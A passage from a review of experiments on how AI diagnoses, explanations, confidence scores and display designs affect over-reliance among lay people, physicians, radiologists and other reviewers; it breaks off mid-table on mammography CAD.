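*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with lay people. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photos showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. A model was right about ten of the photos and wrong about two.

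In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, in which they typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photos. The model was right on an average of 9.5 photos. Another 320 medical students did the same task.

All participants saw the model's diagnosis and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other three groups also saw one kind of explanation:

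- a heatmap of the areas that contributed most to the diagnosis
- three similar photos with the same diagnosis
- a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images

The researchers gave GPT-4V the other model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reason for it. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of, but not to say if it disagreed.

*Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes the published version, and the main figures it reports match those in the preprint.

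### What happened to lay people's accuracy

With the model's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. They improved almost entirely by recognizing more harmless moles, and got no better at spotting melanoma. The table shows how each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
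| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so when accuracy on wrong diagnoses fell by 21.1 points, over-reliance rose by the same amount. When people saw the diagnosis without an explanation, over-reliance rose by about 70% as much. Danry and colleagues found almost the same proportion in their experiment on news headlines.

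Compared with the diagnosis alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. The explanation therefore improves overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 58% of the time, and this model was right 83% of the time.

Neither of those two differences was statistically significant by itself, but the written explanation significantly widened the gap between how much the model helped when it was right and how much it hurt when it was wrong (p = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that the text made people follow the model more, but the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

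### Why the written explanations persuaded people

In one case, the model mistook an unusual-looking but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely cited signs that were absent, and more often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see, such as an irregular border. A dermatologist knows roughly how irregular a border has to be before it matters, but most lay people don't.

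The experiment may have made this worse. Before starting, participants learned a standard checklist for melanoma covering features such as asymmetry, border and color. GPT-4V was prompted to use the same checklist, so its explanations repeated criteria that participants had just learned but had hardly practiced applying.

Xu and colleagues suggest that written explanations persuade because they connect what people can see to a conclusion in confident, fluent language. People have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar photos for themselves. Someone who reads "irregular border" may also start to see one in the photo. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how fluent or confident the text was. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

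*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article by Zewe, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's tables support a narrower claim. Three dermatologists rated how correct and how informative each explanation was, and the researchers classed an explanation as low quality if its average on either rating was below 3 out of 5.

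When the model was right, low-quality text improved lay people's accuracy by 11–12 points more than low-quality heatmaps did, and by about 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar photos. When the model was wrong, the study detected no more harm from low-quality text than from the other two, but high-quality text lowered accuracy by 12 points more than high-quality heatmaps did.

Lay people followed poor explanations when these supported a right answer, but the clearest sign of extra harm came from explanations that dermatologists rated correct and informative. The dermatologists agreed only moderately, and each lay person saw just two wrong diagnoses, so this comparison needs repeating. If the result holds up, removing vague explanations wouldn't solve the problem.

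### Were the physicians hard to mislead?

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the model's diagnosis and confidence raised this by 25.8 percentage points. The gains were smaller with explanations: 21.6 points with heatmaps, 21.0 with similar photos and 17.7 with text. These differences could be due to chance.

When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the model's errors, and Columbia DBMI describes their expertise as a firewall against those errors.

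The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because accuracy of 11.5% can't fall very far. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis has over-relied on the model, but the accuracy score stays the same. The preprint doesn't report how often physicians adopted the model's wrong answers.

There is too little data to show whether wrong advice leads physicians to abandon correct diagnoses. About half of the physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and they made roughly 190 of these initial judgments on cases where the model was wrong. If they were as accurate on these cases as on the rest, only about 22 of those judgments were correct, or five or six for each of the four displays.

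The physicians were also reluctant to follow the model when it was right. The model was right about 80% of the time on the main conditions tested, but the physicians' first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time with its help. They therefore ranked the model's diagnosis first in at most about two-fifths of the cases where it was correct. Some of their apparent resistance to the model's errors could come from this general reluctance rather than from recognizing which diagnoses were wrong.

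### Comparing physicians with students

The medical students did the same task as the physicians, so they are a better comparison group than the lay people. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got wrong every case that the model got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also about seven points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

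This measure doesn't distinguish people who follow the model from people who get a hard case wrong on their own. Someone who ignores the model and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of missing two cases in a row and a 69% chance of missing three, and would then count as deferential. Physicians may have scored better partly because they knew more dermatology, whether or not they were better at judging the model's advice.

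The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Less skilled people probably do rely on the model more, but they are also more likely to miss both photos that it got wrong.

According to Columbia DBMI, resistance to errors increased directly with clinical experience. The pattern is less consistent in the preprint's table for students and physicians. People with 10–20 years of experience were significantly less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but the difference was not significant for people with 5–10 years or more than 20.

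Written explanations may have had one benefit for physicians. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. But this seems to compare physicians with each other, so it may mean only that the more accurate physicians were also more confident. It doesn't necessarily show that physicians could tell which of their own answers to doubt, which a reviewer needs to do.

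### Seeing the model's answer first

In both experiments, some participants saw the model's diagnosis before giving their own. After they answered, the model's diagnosis disappeared and they could reconsider. If they had become anchored on the model's diagnosis, it could still influence their second answer.

Columbia DBMI reports that people deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, especially physicians who read written explanations. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians in that group was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's recommendation came first. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. It was not statistically significant, and neither was the average increase of 8.4 points among lay people.

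Order also made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, which is sensible, but their data only weakly support it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest the opposite in a study of radiologists. They cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Early suggestions may have more influence in general, which would help when they are right and harm when they are wrong.

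### Three formats for radiologists

That study is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, which makes 2,020 assessments. Some worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

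- a standard answer with one diagnosis and little or no reasoning
- a list of five possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood, with a short reason for each
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists were 12.2 points more accurate with the step-by-step reasoning than when working alone. The gains of 5.0 points with the standard answer and 2.5 with the list could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors.

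The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, this means the diagnosis at the top.

| GPT-4's advice | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
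| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The step-by-step reasoning did not reduce over-reliance compared with the standard answer. When the explanation was also wrong, radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses with either format. They followed more of the right diagnoses with the step-by-step reasoning, especially when the explanation contained errors.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists who read the reasoning got better advice. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the standard answer and 13 for the first answer in the list. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard answer. The reasoning had no significant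 advantage.

They point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better. Reasoning may therefore have some benefit of its own, but the simple comparison of 12.2 points with 5.0 and 2.5 exaggerates it.

The results for the list are more worrying, as radiologists followed 63–80% of its wrong first choices. A list should have encouraged caution, because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make the list seem complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

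Some of the wrong first choices may have been close to correct, since the study counted only fully correct diagnoses as right. For one patient with melanoma of the eye, the list began with "metastatic carcinoma", a different kind of cancer that has spread. The formats also made errors on different cases, seven for the list and only four for the step-by-step reasoning, so the difference between 80% and 30% may partly reflect which cases were involved.

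GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so none of the formats produced complementary performance. The study used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and current models would probably make fewer errors on these cases.

### Correct explanations for wrong advice

An explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) therefore assessed the two separately. Three expert radiologists judged whether each piece of AI advice was right and rated the correctness of its explanation from 1 to 7. The researchers then split the explanations into two groups at the midpoint of the ratings.

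| | Explanation in the less correct half | Explanation in the more correct half |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays with a suggested finding such as pneumonia and said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The advice was right 70% of the time. It came with no explanation for 20 X-rays, a heatmap for 20, text for 20, and both for 20. A model trained on real radiology reports wrote the text.

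Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (no explanation, text, heatmaps, or both). When the advice was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. The worst combination was wrong advice with a comparatively correct text explanation, which made people about ten points more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation.

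Text and heatmaps together worked best when a good explanation came with right advice or a poor one with wrong advice. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without an explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. The heatmap may have given people something to check the text against. When a good explanation came with wrong advice, or a poor one with right advice, people did better without explanations than with heatmaps.

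This supports the failure-indicator criterion, because explanations helped when they were worse for wrong advice than for right advice. But a developer can't achieve this by making every explanation more accurate, since a more accurate explanation of a wrong diagnosis is also more misleading. The researchers chose cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality. They note that explanations of wrong advice normally contain much less correct information, so a real system might produce fewer misleading cases than the experiment included.

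Participants preferred the text explanations and ranked the heatmaps last on average. They thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. Explanations also slowed them down, from 36 seconds per X-ray with no explanation to about 43 with text. Highlights saved time in several of the earlier experiments, but a doctor still has to look at the whole X-ray even when part of it is highlighted.

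### Deliberately biased models

A heatmap should be most useful when a model relies on something unrelated to the disease. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the causes of patients' breathing failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which favored pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

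| Help given | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

Clinicians lost 11 points with the biased models, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of them. The margin of error runs from about three points of harm to seven of benefit, so the difference could be due to chance, but the study doesn't rule out a modest improvement. It shows that clinicians can't be relied on to notice a badly biased model from its heatmaps.

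### Averages that leave out the errors

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists with a model's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they identified correctly, rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

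With explanations, 34 dermatologists became more accurate, 20 became less accurate, and 22 did not change. These figures don't show whether accuracy improved when the model was right or when it was wrong. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust. If confidence or trust also rises when the model is wrong, over-reliance could increase.

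*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did report results separately for right and wrong predictions. In its experiment, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. The paper reports that explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The average effect is therefore a gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9), close to the dermatologists' 2.8.

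Another version of the paper by Khanna and colleagues gives different figures, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. Both versions describe the same number of students and decisions, so the difference probably comes from the analysis. The harm is similar in both, but the average benefit is smaller in this version, at about 1.9 points. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

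Average results also vary across the wider literature. Of the 13 studies in a 2025 scoping review, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

### How far expertise protects

In Zewe's article, Xu argues that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. This doesn't fit the physicians in the study, whose own first diagnosis was wrong almost nine times out of ten, though it may describe many other doctors well. The physicians in the study may have rejected the model's wrong predictions because they preferred their own wrong diagnoses.

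The radiologists are a better test because they were working in their own field. They still followed more than a quarter of the wrong diagnoses in the standard format and most of those at the top of a list. Even on cases that matched their specialty, radiologists with the list did not do significantly better than those without AI, though radiologists with step-by-step reasoning did. Expertise may protect doctors from an implausible explanation but still leave them open to a plausible error at the top of a familiar kind of list.

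Expertise also has to cover the case at hand if it is to help clinicians verify a prediction. Kayser and colleagues chose doctors who knew enough to read an X-ray but might still want help, and text that sounded correct misled them. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' rating study also accepted most of the wrong predictions.

A stronger test would use cases that clinicians usually get right on their own but the model gets wrong. Each clinician would give a diagnosis, see the model's answer with or without highlighted evidence, and answer again. The researchers would count how many clinicians abandoned a right diagnosis and how many replaced a wrong diagnosis with the model's. Another group would see the model's answer from the start, since giving a diagnosis first may make people less likely to follow the model's errors. Including students, general doctors and specialists would show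 whether experience reduces these errors or only makes people more accurate before they see the model's answer.

### What case descriptions leave out

These experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions or images, in place of patients. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study saw only a photo, without the patient's age or medical history, and couldn't examine the skin. In practice, a doctor could ask how long a rash had been there, and the answer might expose an error that no explanation of the photo would reveal. Experiments with vignettes may therefore overstate how often doctors miss a model's errors.

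A diagnosis is also only one step in a patient's care. Xu and colleagues asked physicians whether they would order a biopsy or refer the patient to a dermatologist, either of which may be the best response to an unclear photo. Diagnostic accuracy doesn't account for that choice. It also weights all mistakes equally, so mistaking a cancer of the immune cells in the skin for eczema counts the same as the reverse. Spitzer and colleagues say they didn't measure the harm that wrong decisions could cause.

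The AI was wrong in roughly 17–35% of cases. As in the experiments with online workers, such frequent errors may have made participants more careful than they would be at work. Kayser and colleagues also enforced breaks and doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth of participants. None of these experiments followed clinicians long enough to see whether they keep checking the evidence once they are used to the system being right.

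## Experiments that change how evidence is shown

If reviewers stop checking because the system is usually right, a different display might get them to check again. Warren and colleagues sort the remedies into two groups. Some push people to weigh the evidence themselves, for example by delaying or hiding the prediction. Others show people how reliable the system is, such as with a confidence score. Either kind could also just make people more skeptical of every prediction.

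### Deciding before seeing the prediction

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes a person think, such as a doctor's checklist or a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photos of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavor.

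A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the flavor similarity and carbohydrate saving of each. On a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- they decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
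- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

The table covers the meals that the AI got wrong.

| Help given | Picked the right ingredient | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Picked another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points. But people without AI picked the right ingredient for 49% of the meals where the AI was wrong, so wrong suggestions still made people much less accurate. For the complete answer, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

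Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. These averages imply that people accepted about 72% of right suggestions shown immediately and 67% with forcing, so under-reliance rose by about five points.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than waiting. In the dermatology experiments, the order made no significant difference to accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues didn't compare how long people took, but a 30-second wait on each of 1,000 medical codes would add more than eight hours of work.

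### Who benefited, and what users disliked

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the midpoint. Forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people already inclined to think hard, and could widen the gap between them and others.

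The evidence for this gap is mixed. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, the first from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. The second group also started with less over-reliance, because its members more often picked a wrong ingredient that the AI had not suggested.

Users found the forcing designs more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking also trusted the AI less with forcing (3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.89) and were less keen to use the system often. Less trust may be reasonable when a system is wrong a quarter of the time. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a developer who chose a display by user ratings could easily pick one that increases over-reliance.

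### Evidence for several answers, with no recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that systems stop recommending an answer. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and defends that advice. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, all but three chose Prudence.

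Miller calls this approach evaluative AI. He argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer and look for support for it. But experts usually use intuition to narrow the possibilities, then look for evidence for and against each one. He intends the approach for important, rare decisions that leave time to explore, where a person is accountable for the result.

For the patient with neuropathy, this kind of display would show evidence for and against both E11.9 and E11.40. The sentence about numb feet would appear as evidence against E11.9 and for E11.40. This works only if the system includes E11.40 among the options, and it can't show evidence for all 70,000 codes. Hospital coding is also frequent and hurried, so it isn't the kind of work Miller has in mind.

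### Two tests of Miller's proposal

In Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from six facts about the house, such as its age and location. Each fact had a weight for each price:

weight = log [P(fact | this price) / P(fact | other prices)]

Suppose that 60% of high-priced houses are new and 20% of the others are. Being new then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favor of "high". A negative weight counts against a price. The model adds up the weights and predicts the price with the highest total. It was wrong about half of the houses in the experiment.

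| What people saw | Wrong predictions accepted | Right predictions rejected | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 |
| Evidence for all three prices, prediction hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 |

For people who didn't see the prediction, "accepted" means they chose the same price as the model. Showing people evidence for all three prices reduced over-reliance by about 21 points and raised under-reliance by about seven, with no significant change in the time they took.

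This trade-off is good when half of the predictions are wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time, then at the same rates, for every 1,000 predictions, people would accept about 21 fewer wrong ones but reject about 60 more right ones.

The researchers asked another 95 people to explain their choices. When the evidence for two prices was about equally strong, people noticed the uncertainty and used their own judgment. But for one house whose actual price was high, all the evidence favored "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose "medium". The evidence comes from the same model as the prediction, so when the model is confidently wrong, the evidence for its answer will look strong too.

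*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 375 people estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each person. One group got no recommendation but could click to see evidence for and against. This group was the least accurate of the five, although the differences could be due to chance. They took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Only 57 of the 91 people in the group opened the evidence in every round.

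Accuracy here is an average over all cases, so it doesn't show whether over-reliance changed. The task may also explain the difference from Le and colleagues' result. When there are only two possible answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so showing both sides adds little to an ordinary explanation. With three prices, people could see that two were almost equally likely. Kornowicz's participants also had to ask for the evidence, so they could easily skip it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that Miller's approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

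### Arguments for two competing answers

Debate is another way to present both sides. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a given answer to a question about each story. Half of the answers were wrong. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, whether or not it was right.

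One question was what showed that a space pilot was humble. The right answer was that he didn't realize people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The writer arguing for the wrong answer pointed to the banquet where the pilot received a gold watch, and quoted a line about how he would have preferred something more tangible. The quotation is accurate, but it doesn't show that he was humble.

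The 194 readers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, too little time to read the story. All of them could open the story, and some also saw the quotations, either alone or with the arguments. Clicking a quotation highlighted it in the story.

Readers were most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with only the story. The median reader took 54 seconds with the quotations alone, 57 with the arguments added, and 69 with only the story. Readers who said they read the quotations did better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

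Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments failed because each writer worked alone and couldn't point out the flaws in the other side's case. A debate with several turns might work better. The time limit may also have contributed, though readers in pilot tests did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds. A quarter of the readers surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments, but their mistrust wasn't related to how well they did.

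The results with quotations support Miller's proposal more than the results with arguments do. The quotations gave readers evidence for both answers without recommending either, and readers became faster and more accurate. However, people had selected the quotations, and a model might select worse ones. When ChatGPT argued both sides in Si and colleagues' experiment, people agreed less with both its correct and its incorrect verdicts.

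### Telling people how reliable the prediction is

A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 90 participants mentioned using the score, and 27% of them said they tended to distrust predictions that scored below some threshold. This is a sensible way to use the score, but it doesn't help people catch wrong predictions that score above the threshold.

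*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared showing people a model's confidence scores with showing them its accuracy on similar past cases, a less common display. The 272 participants judged whether each of 40 people in California earned more than $80,000. The model was wrong about eight, which the researchers chose so that its confidence scores were low for four and misleadingly high for the other four.

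The researchers found similar cases by training a decision tree to predict where the model makes errors. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the share of the group that the model had classified correctly. In one example, the display showed that the model was right for 82.5% of similar people and 80% of people overall.

People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Showing them the AI's prediction raised this to 79.0%, and adding the statement that the AI was 80% accurate raised it to 79.6%, but neither gain was significant. People did significantly better when they saw the AI's confidence score (82.5%) or its accuracy on similar cases (81.5%), but they didn't report understanding the AI any better.

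The next table gives estimates calculated from the published regressions, for a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

| Shown with the prediction | Right predictions accepted | Confident errors accepted | Less confident errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 85% | 61% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 88% | 69% |
| Confidence score | 97% | 94% | 49% |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 97% | 91% | 47% |

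The two successful displays, a confidence score and accuracy on similar cases, made people accept more of the model's confident errors and fewer of its other errors. These changes were statistically significant. The two kinds of error were equally common in this experiment. On these estimates, showing a confidence score would increase over-reliance if more than about 57% of a model's errors were confident. For accuracy on similar cases, the threshold would be about 70%.

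A later article, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), appears to describe the same study. Wang wrote it with four co-authors, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper. They report that showing accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The earlier paper's tables don't support this. People accepted confident errors slightly less often with this display than with a confidence score, but the difference wasn't significant. They accepted these errors more often with the display than with the prediction alone.

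### Confidence, explanations and effortful thinking

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalyzed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw a local explanation, which showed how much each fact about the applicant had influenced the prediction. Others saw rules or a summary of how the model behaves.

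When the AI was correct, both high confidence and local explanations made people more likely to accept its answer. According to the regression, people accepted about 49% of correct predictions when confidence was low and the explanation was general, and 81% when confidence was high and the explanation was local.

When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, local explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition, who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and increased it among people with a high need for cognition, who do. Cau and Spano suggest that local explanations inadvertently persuade analytical people. If so, people who think harder about an explanation aren't necessarily better at rejecting it.

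This result is based on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The size of the effect is also unclear. For the first group, the text reports a fall in over-reliance from 28% to 11%, but the regression table implies a fall from 81% to 62% for job applications. The lower figures may refer to loans. Either way, the finding is too uncertain to justify giving people different displays according to their personality.

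### Flagging doubtful steps

A system could also direct people to the weakest part of an explanation. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, built one that predicts outcomes such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from years of medical records. It quotes passages from the record and writes a reasoning step for each. A second model, the verifier, estimates how likely each step is to be sound and flags doubtful ones with the probable type of error. The researchers trained the verifier on explanations in which another model had planted mistakes.

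One explanation gives a child an 84% chance of ADHD, citing a family history of the condition and birth at 32 weeks. Both facts can be true and relevant even if the child doesn't have ADHD, so there would be no error in either step for the verifier to flag. The verifier checks only the written explanation, not the whole record, so it also can't detect contrary evidence the explanation leaves out.

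Nobody has tested whether these flags help people catch errors. Seven medical students rated the explanations, and six preferred them to two alternatives. But they couldn't see the patients' records and had to assume that the predictions and quotations were correct. The absence of a flag might reassure people, as the green check marks seem to have done in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of agents. Li and colleagues warn that clinicians may trust a fluent, well-cited explanation that is wrong, and say the verifier only partly protects against this.

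### Better judgment or more doubt

The table gives d' and c, estimated from the acceptance rates. Here a c closer to zero means more skepticism, and values can be meaningfully compared only within an experiment.

| Change to the display | d' before | d' after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | 0.22 | 0.49 | −0.47 | −0.19 |
| Hiding the prediction but keeping its evidence | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.78 | −0.16 |
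| Hiding the prediction and showing evidence for every option | 0.28 | 0.61 | −0.78 | −0.39 |
| Stating overall accuracy | 0.87 | 0.84 | −1.05 | −1.20 |
| Adding a confidence score | 0.87 | 1.25 | −1.05 | −1.19 |
| Adding accuracy on similar cases | 0.87 | 1.36 | −1.05 | −1.17 |

Hiding the prediction and showing only its evidence made people more skeptical without helping them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Stating the model's overall accuracy made people more willing to accept predictions, whether right or wrong. Cognitive forcing and showing evidence for every option seem to have made people both more skeptical and better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Showing confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases also improved this ability, but without making people more skeptical overall.

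The improvements probably have different causes. Forcing gives people a chance to use what they already know, and they could find the right ingredient on their own about half the time for meals that the AI got wrong. Confidence scores, and evidence that is evenly divided between options, help when the model's confidence is low. None of these displays has been shown to reduce errors that the model makes with high confidence and the reviewer can't recognize.

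Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to change the decision, chosen partly by the AI's uncertainty. This would save time and annoy users less, but it would miss errors the AI makes with high confidence, which confidence scores make more persuasive. A system could also require users to decide independently on a random sample of confident predictions.

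## Use in deployed systems, and what regulators require

In the experiments described so far, people knew they were being studied, and most of them saw far more wrong predictions than they would at work. Records of routine use avoid both problems, but they rarely show why a reviewer made a decision. The longest record comes from breast screening, where software has marked suspicious areas for radiologists since the 1990s. AI search now provides a much larger record, because many answers include links that people can open or ignore.

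### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyzes a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and marks areas that may contain cancer. A radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography*.

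Alberdi and colleagues (2004) tested how film readers perform when computer-aided detection (CAD) marks the wrong place on a mammogram or fails to mark a cancer at all. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with CAD, and 19 others judged the same sets without it. Half of the sets showed cancer, and CAD had failed on an unusually large share of those. Readers with CAD found fewer cancers on average than readers without it, and the difference was largest for the cancers on which CAD had failed.

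Later laboratory experiments found the same pattern, and *The message matters* reviews several of them. People using CAD missed fewer cancers than people without it when it marked the right place, but more when it marked nothing or the wrong place. Wrong marks also led to more false alarms.

A mark can affect both where people look and what they conclude. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when CAD had marked the wrong place. They had found the mass, so the mark seems to have changed how they judged it.

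Showing the marks later may help. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched the image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks immediately, with no increase in false alarms. However, they missed 11% of correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% for people who saw the marks immediately.

### More recalls, or better ones

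In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms with and without CAD. All the mammograms had originally been judged normal, but 31 of the women developed cancer before their next screening. The table gives d', which measures how well the radiologists told cancer from non-cancer, and c, which here measures their reluctance to recall women. Both are calculated from the published counts.

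| Reading | Cancers identified | Women without cancer recalled | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CAD | 190 of 589 (32%) | 287 of 1,691 (17%) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
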